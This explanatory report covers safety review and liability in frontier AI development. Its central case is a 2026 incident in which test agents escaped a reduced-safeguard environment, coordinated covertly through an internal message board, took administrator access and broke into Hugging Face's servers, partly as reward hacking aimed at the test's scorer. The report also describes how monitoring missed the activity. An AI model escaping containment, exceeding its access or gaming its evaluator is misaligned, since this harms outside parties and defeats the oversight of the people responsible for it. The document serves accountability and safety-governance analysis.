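# Safety review and liability for hazards in frontier AI development

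## What a hazard is in frontier AI development, and who can answer for it

Frontier AI development is the building and testing of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A handful of companies do most of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their work can harm people who aren't their customers. For example, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Societies have two main ways to hold a company responsible for such dangers. A reviewer with the power to delay the work can check it beforehand, or a court can make the company pay afterwards. Older dangerous industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, use both and have long experience of how each can fail.

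A hazard is a condition or activity that can cause harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A can of petrol in a garage is a hazard because it could fuel a fire that burns down the house. Moving the can away from the boiler lowers the risk but leaves the hazard in place. Similarly, a model that can find and exploit software flaws is a hazard for as long as it exists, even if cutting its computer off from the internet lowers the risk. The distinction matters because a fire inspector can order the petrol removed before there is a fire, while a court ordinarily can't award damages until a fire has caused harm.

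The developer is the company that trains a model and controls its design, testing and safeguards. A deployer is a business or person that uses someone else's model, such as a bank that builds a customer-service agent on it.

### The stages at which a model can do harm

A model is a vast array of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Ramakrishnan, describes how training produces these weights. A learning algorithm feeds the model text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. Later rounds reward the model for correct answers in coding and mathematics, and developers connect it to tools so that it can act on a computer. Engineers choose the data and the overall architecture, but they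 don't write the weights by hand and largely can't interpret them. So at this stage the developer fully controls the safeguards but does not fully understand what it is making. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that danger can begin here, because a model may acquire the ability to deceive people or get round safety measures before anyone has used it for a particular purpose.

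In capability testing, staff measure what the model can do, including whether it can do dangerous things. Models normally refuse dangerous requests, which would distort the results, so testers sometimes use a "helpful-only" version that complies with every request. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used one to test how much its Claude Mythos Preview model could help people with virology. Because a helpful-only model doesn't refuse, safety depends much more on the test environment, which the developer also builds. A few outsiders may get access to the model at this stage. For example, OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluation group, three weeks of access to GPT-5 before its launch.

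Testing is one form of internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines the term more narrowly, requiring that the system already be doing useful work. Internal deployment can last a long time. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before the public launch. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then gave it only to a few cybersecurity partners because it was good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws.

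Inside the company, a model may hold permissions that no customer would get, such as writing to the company's own code, starting training runs or calling on other AI systems. The harms Delaney and colleagues fear most from this are sabotage of the company's research, misuse of a dangerous capability by an insider, and an unauthorised copy of the weights. Such a copy ends the developer's control, because whoever holds it can train the safeguards away. Kwon and Casper worry as much about how little outsiders can see. An internal system doesn't get the user complaints, tests by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny by rivals that a public product gets, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

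In much thinking about AI risk, the main decision is whether to release a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats release as the step a developer takes once it has judged the risk acceptable, and adds that uncertainty about downstream effects makes this judgement hard. How much control the developer keeps depends on the kind of release. Under closed release, the usual approach at the frontier, customers use the model through a website or a programming interface and have no access to the weights, so the developer can monitor for suspicious use, require proof of identity and cut a customer off. Under open release, the developer publishes the weights and cannot recall them.

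After release, deployers add their own instructions and tools to the model, and sometimes train it further. A bank knows its customers and what its agent may do to their accounts, while the developer knows how the model behaves under pressure, so each lacks information the other has. But many more people can notice problems at this stage. The developer therefore has the most control in the months before release, when outsiders can see least.

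### Four places where responsibility can sit

| Who | What they know | What they can stop | When they act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's engineers and managers | The design, the test results and the shortcuts | Any part of the work | From the first design decision |
| Its internal safety reviewers | What the engineers show them and what they find for themselves | A test or release, so far as management lets them | Before a test, an internal deployment or a release |
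| Outside overseers, such as regulators and auditors | What the developer reports and what they have a right to inspect | Whatever a statute or contract allows | Mostly before harm, at fixed points or on inspection |
| Courts | What the two sides bring out in evidence | Usually little in advance; they can order payment | After harm, often years after |

Parties further down the table know less but also depend less on the developer. Engineers and managers know the most, but they also have a product to finish, and Kierans and colleagues cite competition between companies as a reason to expect limited safety work. Internal reviewers face less deadline pressure, but the same company pays them, and its managers decide how much a refusal counts.

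Outside overseers are independent but currently have little information to work with. California and New York each require frontier developers by law to report on the risks of using their models internally. Kwon and Casper observe that these reports are summaries without the underlying test data, and that neither law sets up an independent check on them. They contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must give the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols before and during testing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose an internal model's capabilities, uses and safeguards, and how these are governed. Some of this would have to go to regulators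 privately, since a published account of safeguards can help attackers.

Courts act last, but they don't need a new statute to hold developers liable. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. It covers carelessness in deploying models internally and in guarding their weights. Product liability, which concerns defective goods, may not cover either, because nothing is sold.

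### Control before harm and payment after it

Lawyers and economists call the work of outside overseers *ex ante* oversight, because it applies before harm occurs, and the duty to pay for harm afterwards *ex post* liability. The standard comparison of the two is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. It identifies four factors that determine which is preferable: who knows more about the danger, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

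A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts most of this into algebra. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if one happens. Society does best when the company minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that faces only liability minimises something smaller:

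*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the company's assets, which are the most it can pay. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets could cause $100 billion of harm and would have a 50% chance of being sued for it. Its expected liability after an accident is $10 billion, so it takes as much care as a $10 billion accident would justify. It would take the same care if the possible harm were $1 trillion.

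Regulation has a different weakness, which is that the regulator in the model knows how danger varies across the industry but not which company poses which danger. It therefore sets one standard, at the level of care that suits the average company, so safer companies spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Regulation works better than liability when suits are unlikely enough, when assets are small enough, or when the companies are similar enough. In intermediate cases, using both is best. The regulator can set a somewhat lower standard than it would need without liability, and the fear of paying damages leads the riskier companies to exceed it. If that fear is too weak to make any company exceed the standard, liability adds nothing.

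Developers know far more about their models than any official does, which favors liability for frontier AI. But Shavell also considers a regulator who knows something about the danger that companies do not, and who can correct them when they underestimate it. An agency that collected incident reports from every developer might be in that position. Ramakrishnan notes that the threat of damages can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers, because what they find may later help a plaintiff. If so, relying on liability would reduce some of the knowledge that was the main reason to choose it.

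Developers' limited ability to pay favours regulation, at least for the worst accidents. Frontier developers are large companies, but Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for accidents* that firms often cause harm well beyond their assets, and regulation does not depend on what a firm can pay. The chance of a suit varies with the kind of harm. A company that finds an intruder in its servers may well trace the intrusion to a developer, but people who fell ill from a pathogen made with a stolen model's help would probably never learn whose model it was.

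Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because it costs money only when harm happens, while inspectors must be paid even when none does. The advantage is smaller than this suggests, because resolving claims is expensive. Estimates that Shavell cites put legal and other costs at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. A regulator would also have few sites to watch, because there are so few companies at the frontier.

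Shavell thought it broadly sensible that societies used liability for everyday injuries and direct regulation for serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI seems to involve both kinds of risk. A chatbot that gives one user dangerous advice resembles the everyday case, with a known victim and a defendant who can pay damages, while a model that could help someone start an epidemic is closer to the serious hazards. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the foundation of AI liability but considers liability alone inadequate and also calls for oversight before harm occurs.

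### Why scholars borrow from older industries, and where the fit is poor

Writers compare frontier AI to nuclear power and aviation because all three combine complicated technology with the possibility of disaster. Kierans and colleagues choose nuclear power for its experience with accidents too large for any industry to compensate, and aviation software for its strict documentation and outside checking. They describe a disagreement over how closely AI controls should follow those of older industries. Some writers would adopt the older controls with small adjustments. Others have tried hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices on machine learning, and found that the methods reveal real problems but must be combined with continuous monitoring after deployment. Kierans and colleagues side with those who would pick a separate tool for each class of harm.

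*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, many of them about weapons. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that experts dispute its dangers, and that it changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still help, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. That seems right for generating ideas, but it gives less support for copying a nuclear rule and expecting the same result.

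Frontier models are so general that it is hard to say what they are safe for. A developer cannot list everything millions of people will ask of a model the way an aircraft maker can list the conditions in which its aircraft will fly, and next year's model will do more. Developers also have less accident data to work from. Aviation standards draw on a long history of failures, but some of the AI harms that scholars fear most, such as a biological attack with a model's help, have not happened as far as the public record shows, so nobody can estimate their frequency from past cases.

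Frontier AI can cause harm before it is sold, which most existing rules don't account for. Kwon and Casper trace the gaps in current AI law to product regulation, which assumes that danger comes from outside use and that duties begin when a product reaches the market. A nuclear power station is a better comparison than a consumer product, because running it is dangerous whether or not anyone has bought the electricity. But someone can copy a model's weights and carry them away, which isn't possible with a reactor. An internal AI system that calls on other systems and edits their code also has no clear boundary for an inspector to check.

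## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for millions of developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They escaped from a test environment that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards to measure everything the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale, played a smaller part. Most of what outsiders know about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI's own technical report, which records several warnings in the six weeks before the break-in.

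### The warnings of May and June

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an internal software service as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI identifies these people only as "an internal team", so outsiders can't tell whether they had the authority to halt a run. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) dates the sighting to 26 May and notes that nobody shut anything down.

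On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop. They did not know that agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal service the day before. OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July.

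This was probably the best early chance to prevent the intrusion, because the incident responders knew which test was causing the trouble. It is less clear who could have overruled them. OpenAI has since promised to "clarify decision rights" for pausing a test, isolating systems and approving a restart, which suggests these rights were unclear in June.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the alert as "overridden", which is a little stronger than the record supports, since the responders did investigate. They also mention, under this date, about 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages. Those numbers come from a review by two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the on-call staff in June may have seen something much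 smaller.

### The restart of 7 July

Heavy agent activity knocked out the internal service late on 4 July. Staff who investigated the next day found an unauthorised user account and other signs of the administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's report does not identify who approved the restart.

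The people handling this response had enough power to stop the work, since they had just disconnected a service the tests relied on. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. One team had seen it in May, and on-call responders had seen it eight days earlier. The leaders seem to have treated the compromise as a security hole, which they fixed. On 8 July the agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

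OpenAI now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied on 27 June, the run would probably have stopped, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

### The intrusion and its discovery

About 700 agents took part in the intrusion between 10 and 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who said this was partly because models under evaluation run on a separate system that the company does not monitor by default, although it watches its internal coding agents carefully. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

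Hugging Face found the attack with its own AI-assisted detection system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. At that point Hugging Face could defend its servers, but it could not ask anyone to stop the test because it did not know whose agents these were.

OpenAI did not know of its role either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's research systems led staff back to ExploitGym. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role the next day. Booth notes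 that no law required it to, because the reporting laws in California and New York cover only much larger harms.

The shutdown took nine days, even though OpenAI's executives were now receiving regular reports and there was no longer any doubt that the company could order a halt. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs soon after the alert of 19 July and blocked the test entirely on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, 64 days after the first sighting, it shut down one more saved version that staff had missed. The late find suggests that OpenAI had no complete list of where its models were running, and it is now building tools to locate and halt tests across the company.

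### The damage and who else it reached

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, calls the data loss reported by late July "fairly benign" because it consisted of answers to a cybersecurity test, but adds that more sensitive targets are easy to imagine.

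OpenAI's report mentions two outsiders besides Hugging Face. The agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used another person's account on a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" for storage. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. Inside OpenAI, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI paused some model work and delayed its next model, Astra.

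Other cases soon came to light. Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen further security incidents involving OpenAI, and Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta admitted their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) also list attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. They emphasise that all this happened before any outsider had access to the models.

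### Investigations and the California lawsuit

On 31 July, dozens of civil-society groups and academics signed Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). On 3 August, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accusing the company of running an experimental model without reasonable controls. They also told him to preserve the company's records, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026), one of the fifteen, announced a subpoena on 24 August.

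By early November, Nguyen and colleagues had also listed inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and, separately, the attorneys general of California, Montana and Florida. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had also issued an investigative subpoena.

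Delaware has a particular interest because its Department of Justice had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier. Not For Private Gain (2026), which assesses whether OpenAI has kept to the restructuring agreements, argues that attorneys general obtained commitments about these kinds of safety decisions. The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI kept full control over safety and security, so on this argument both the nonprofit and the company's managers have to answer for the restart.

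California sued both the OpenAI nonprofit and the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community. A state can ask a court to stop a public nuisance, which matters here because the harm so far has been modest and the main worry is the next test. California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the conduct. If California wins, a judge would have some control over future testing, which courts don't usually have.

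The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little beyond material it had already published. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards. No court or regulator had announced a penalty over the incident by early December 2026.

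### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the incident to misalignment, meaning the models acted in ways their developer did not intend. Its technical report describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": some tasks in the test may have been impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned work.

OpenAI has good evidence for this account of the agents' behavior. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting answers by unintended routes, a known problem called reward hacking. This may have taught the research model to look for weaknesses in the systems around it. METR and Redwood add that the agents could already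 produce the test's answers when they attacked Hugging Face. The agents spent most of their effort trying to satisfy the automated scorer, and they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Under this explanation, the main remedies are better training and closer monitoring of models, and OpenAI presents the incident as a "warning shot" for the whole industry. This framing makes OpenAI responsible for solving a hard research problem that its competitors share. It also makes the harm look hard to foresee, which could help OpenAI in a negligence lawsuit.

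### The Princeton report on "AI model hazards"

Nguyen, Meyer, Pickersgill and Kshirsagar reject this way of describing the events. In a report for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, they instead analyse the incident in terms of "AI model hazards", by which they mean conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. This usage is narrower than the ordinary one, which covers the capable model itself.

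The authors first argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions. Agents may take many steps without anyone approving each one, but people at OpenAI chose the goals, the test environment and the limits, and chose to loosen the rules for certain workloads. From late May onward, staff had repeated chances to stop, and the authors see no evidence that the agents were beyond control. They find it telling that OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. They warn that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved risk building the company's defence for it.

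On this account, managers are responsible for the particular decisions they made or allowed. Investigators would want to know who let the test continue on 27 June, who approved the restart, and why OpenAI did not monitor evaluations by default. The period METR and Redwood were given to review began on the day of the restart, so they could explain the agents' behavior but not the earlier decisions.

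Nguyen and colleagues object to the word "rogue" for the same reason. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), such language is convenient for AI companies because people who think an agent acted on its own may overlook the humans who set its limits. Alan Woodward, an academic, told Scientific American that the agent had not really run amok. Hugging Face's investigators found no sign of malice. Adrien Carreira, who worked on their technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had only simulated destructive commands.

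"Misaligned" is easier to defend than "rogue" because it describes a gap between what the developer intended and what the model did, without assigning responsibility for preventing it. OpenAI's evidence for why the agents attacked is compatible with the Princeton argument for why the attack succeeded and lasted so long.

The Princeton account is stronger on who was responsible, though, and some of OpenAI's own findings support it. In tests after the incident, running the models with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's automatic review system, which it had not applied to the original tests, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The need for accurate results can explain why OpenAI removed safeguards, but not why it left the original tests unmonitored, since monitoring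 alone would not have changed the score.

Some of the danger would have remained even with careful management. The agents found flaws that the software's makers did not know about, and the employee who spoke to Booth said it was impossible to patch everything a creative AI could do. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit safety systems in nuclear plants, had a simpler criticism. She told Booth that an environment connected to a service for downloading software was never sealed off, whereas nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems.

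California draws on both explanations. Its complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models could deceive and take destructive actions, yet tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If OpenAI did know this, the models' misalignment was a reason for stricter containment and is less of an excuse. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that people had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such an incident. Booth's source said that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. If investigators can establish what managers had heard by 7 July, OpenAI may find it hard to argue that the events were unexpected.

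## Safety review inside the company

When OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible did not know what one team had seen in May and another in June. Internal safety review is meant to prevent this by having people who did not do the work examine a design, test or release, and giving them some power to delay or stop it.

### How engineering review works

NASA's procedure for the space shuttle in the 1980s had most of the usual parts of a safety review. Each contractor reviewed its own hardware and certified in writing that it was ready to fly. The NASA centre that managed the hardware then held a review, the managers of the shuttle programme held another, and headquarters held the last. At each level, engineers presented test results, problems from earlier flights and any requirements they wanted to waive, and a named manager signed. If the people at one level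 decided a problem was settled, the people above might never hear of it.

Other engineering companies do something similar on a smaller scale. The project team submits the design, a list of hazards and their controls, the test data and a list of unsolved problems. Engineers from outside the team question this material and record what has to change. One person then signs to accept the remaining risk, so that an identifiable person is accountable for the decision.

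A good procedure also specifies who may stop the work and where a reviewer can appeal after losing an argument. Many factories let any worker halt a job that looks dangerous, which is sensible because an unnecessary stop usually does little harm and is easy to reverse. A mistaken restart can do far more harm, so fewer people should be able to approve one, and they need to know why the work stopped.

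Reviewers are independent to the extent that the people they check cannot punish them. A safety engineer who reports to the project manager is supervised by someone with a deadline to meet. Moving the engineer to another department helps less if the project still pays for the engineer's hours, because the project can buy fewer of them. Bonuses and promotions also affect independence, especially if they depend on launching on time. But reviewers who are more separate from a project know less about it and rely more on what the project team shows them.

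Banks and many other large companies arrange these roles in a "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, set out in 2013 and revised in 2020. The managers who run an activity are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance staff set standards for those managers and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board so that executives can't suppress the findings. An auditor might pick ten past releases and check whether the reviewers received the data that the procedure requires, but doesn't normally approve releases.

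Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), arguing that it could help them find risks that no team is covering. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor might have noticed the unmonitored tests. The model has a poor record in banking, though. After the 2008 financial crisis, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had given banks a false sense of security and blurred who was responsible, and that risk staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making the money.

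### The Challenger launch decision

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and cold made the rubber slower to spring back and fill the gap. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, already knew that gas sometimes damaged the rings. Six months before the launch, one of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers that a failure could kill the crew.

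On the evening before the launch, with temperatures forecast to fall well below freezing overnight, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA managers at the launch site and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters. The engineers advised against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, which had shown serious leakage past the seals. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, presented this as the company's recommendation.

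The NASA managers strongly objected to Thiokol's recommendation. George Hardy of Marshall said it appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. The managers reasonably pointed out that a launch at 75°F had also shown leakage, so temperature did not obviously explain the damage.

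The engineers could have answered this better with data they already had. Their charts covered only the flights with damaged rings. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, later looked at all the flights and found ring damage on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. A reviewer who had asked for the flights without ring damage would have seen the pattern.

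Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately, but stayed off the line for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their case with photographs and sketches until they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Without polling the engineers, four managers, including Mason and Lund, agreed to recommend launching. Another of the four, Joe Kilminster, read the new recommendation to NASA and signed it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, still argued for a delay.

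The Rogers Commission called the decision to launch Challenger flawed, largely because the top managers who made it did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still opposed it. Marshall's managers considered the matter closed and did not report it to them. The Commission also found that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. For six flights in a row, Mulloy had formally waived a launch restriction imposed because of the joint problem, and few people above him knew.

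Nobody invited safety staff to the teleconference the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in 1986. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, safety staff worked under the managers whose projects they were checking. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, titled its chapter on them "The Silent Safety Program" and recommended a safety office that would report directly to the head of NASA.

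*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's first safety framework, proposes that several groups should each have to sign off on a risky AI deployment, and that each should be able to halt work in an emergency. It argues that a veto would have saved the Challenger crew, because the engineers could advise against the launch but not block it. Thiokol did have something close to a veto, as Hardy had conceded, but its managers gave it up in a private meeting. To make a difference, the veto would have had to belong to the engineers themselves, or to Lund with some protection from Mason. The commentary also warns that a company can easily ignore a sign-off rule if it isn't committed to it.

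The sociologist Diane Vaughan was more doubtful about what rules could have done. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures. Over several years they had seen rings damaged on successful flights and had come to treat the damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance". Something like it may have happened at OpenAI after staff first saw the agents' message board in May. In that case, better forms and signatures would have helped only if someone had still found the behaviour strange enough to report.

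### Columbia and the independent technical authority

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had made a hole in the left wing during launch sixteen days earlier, and the wing failed during re-entry. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for military photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and the managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

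The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found strong similarities to the 1986 Challenger accident. NASA had created a safety office at headquarters after Challenger, but the shuttle programme still paid for much of the safety work done on it. The programme could also waive its own technical requirements, and it was responsible for the budget and the launch schedule.

To separate these jobs, the board called for an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Its role would go well beyond advice, because a programme manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would need its permission, and it would gain nothing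 from flying on time.

NASA set up such an authority in 2004 and 2005 under its chief engineer, and made individual senior engineers personally responsible for particular systems. From 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it moved most of the role into the engineering departments of its centres, which are separate from the programmes. That put the authority closer to the daily work and somewhat further from headquarters. Separate authorities now cover engineering, safety and crew health. They must agree before a programme accepts a serious safety risk, and a dispute can go up both chains of command to the administrator.

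In June 2006, Griffin overruled his safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and his chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, who both opposed launching Discovery because foam could still come off one part of the fuel tank. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that delay would create schedule pressure later. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't show he was right, since most flights with foam strikes had returned safely. The process still worked much better than in 1986, because the person making the decision heard the objections from the people responsible for safety and explained publicly why he was overruling them.

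### The written procedures of the AI developers

OpenAI's main safety review procedure is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews a model's capabilities and safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group receives a report on each. The group then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or someone they designate, who can accept or reject it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

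Under OpenAI's framework, a model's capabilities determine what the company must do. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" level if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

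These rules don't seem to have clearly covered the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. For a High model, the framework requires protection against misalignment only in the cybersecurity category, where it must be in place before "large-scale internal deployment". It's unclear whether testing an unreleased model counts as such deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, covers internally deployed models only "in some cases". An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to internal deployment but objected that the Preparedness Framework commits the company to little, because it doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

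The first real test of the Critical level came a few weeks after the break-in, on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, while much of the rest was delayed. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described the safeguards for its release.

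These measures were expensive. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. But OpenAI must halt only until it has specified safeguards for a Critical model, and it wrote those safeguards itself while it had a valuable model that depended on them. The framework gives no outsider the power to reject them as too weak.

OpenAI has since made it easier to stop work. It now requires monitoring of all evaluations with tools, and of one major form of training, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious alerts go immediately to the safety, security and research teams. In November the company announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads (listed in OpenAI's *Safety* news). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*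 (2026) that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and that staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds. The manual cutoff would have helped in July only after someone had decided to use it.

Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company removed that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

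There is a good case for the change. If only the most careful company pauses, its less careful rivals take the lead. The old trigger also depended on knowing when a model had crossed a threshold. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for AI research ability, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

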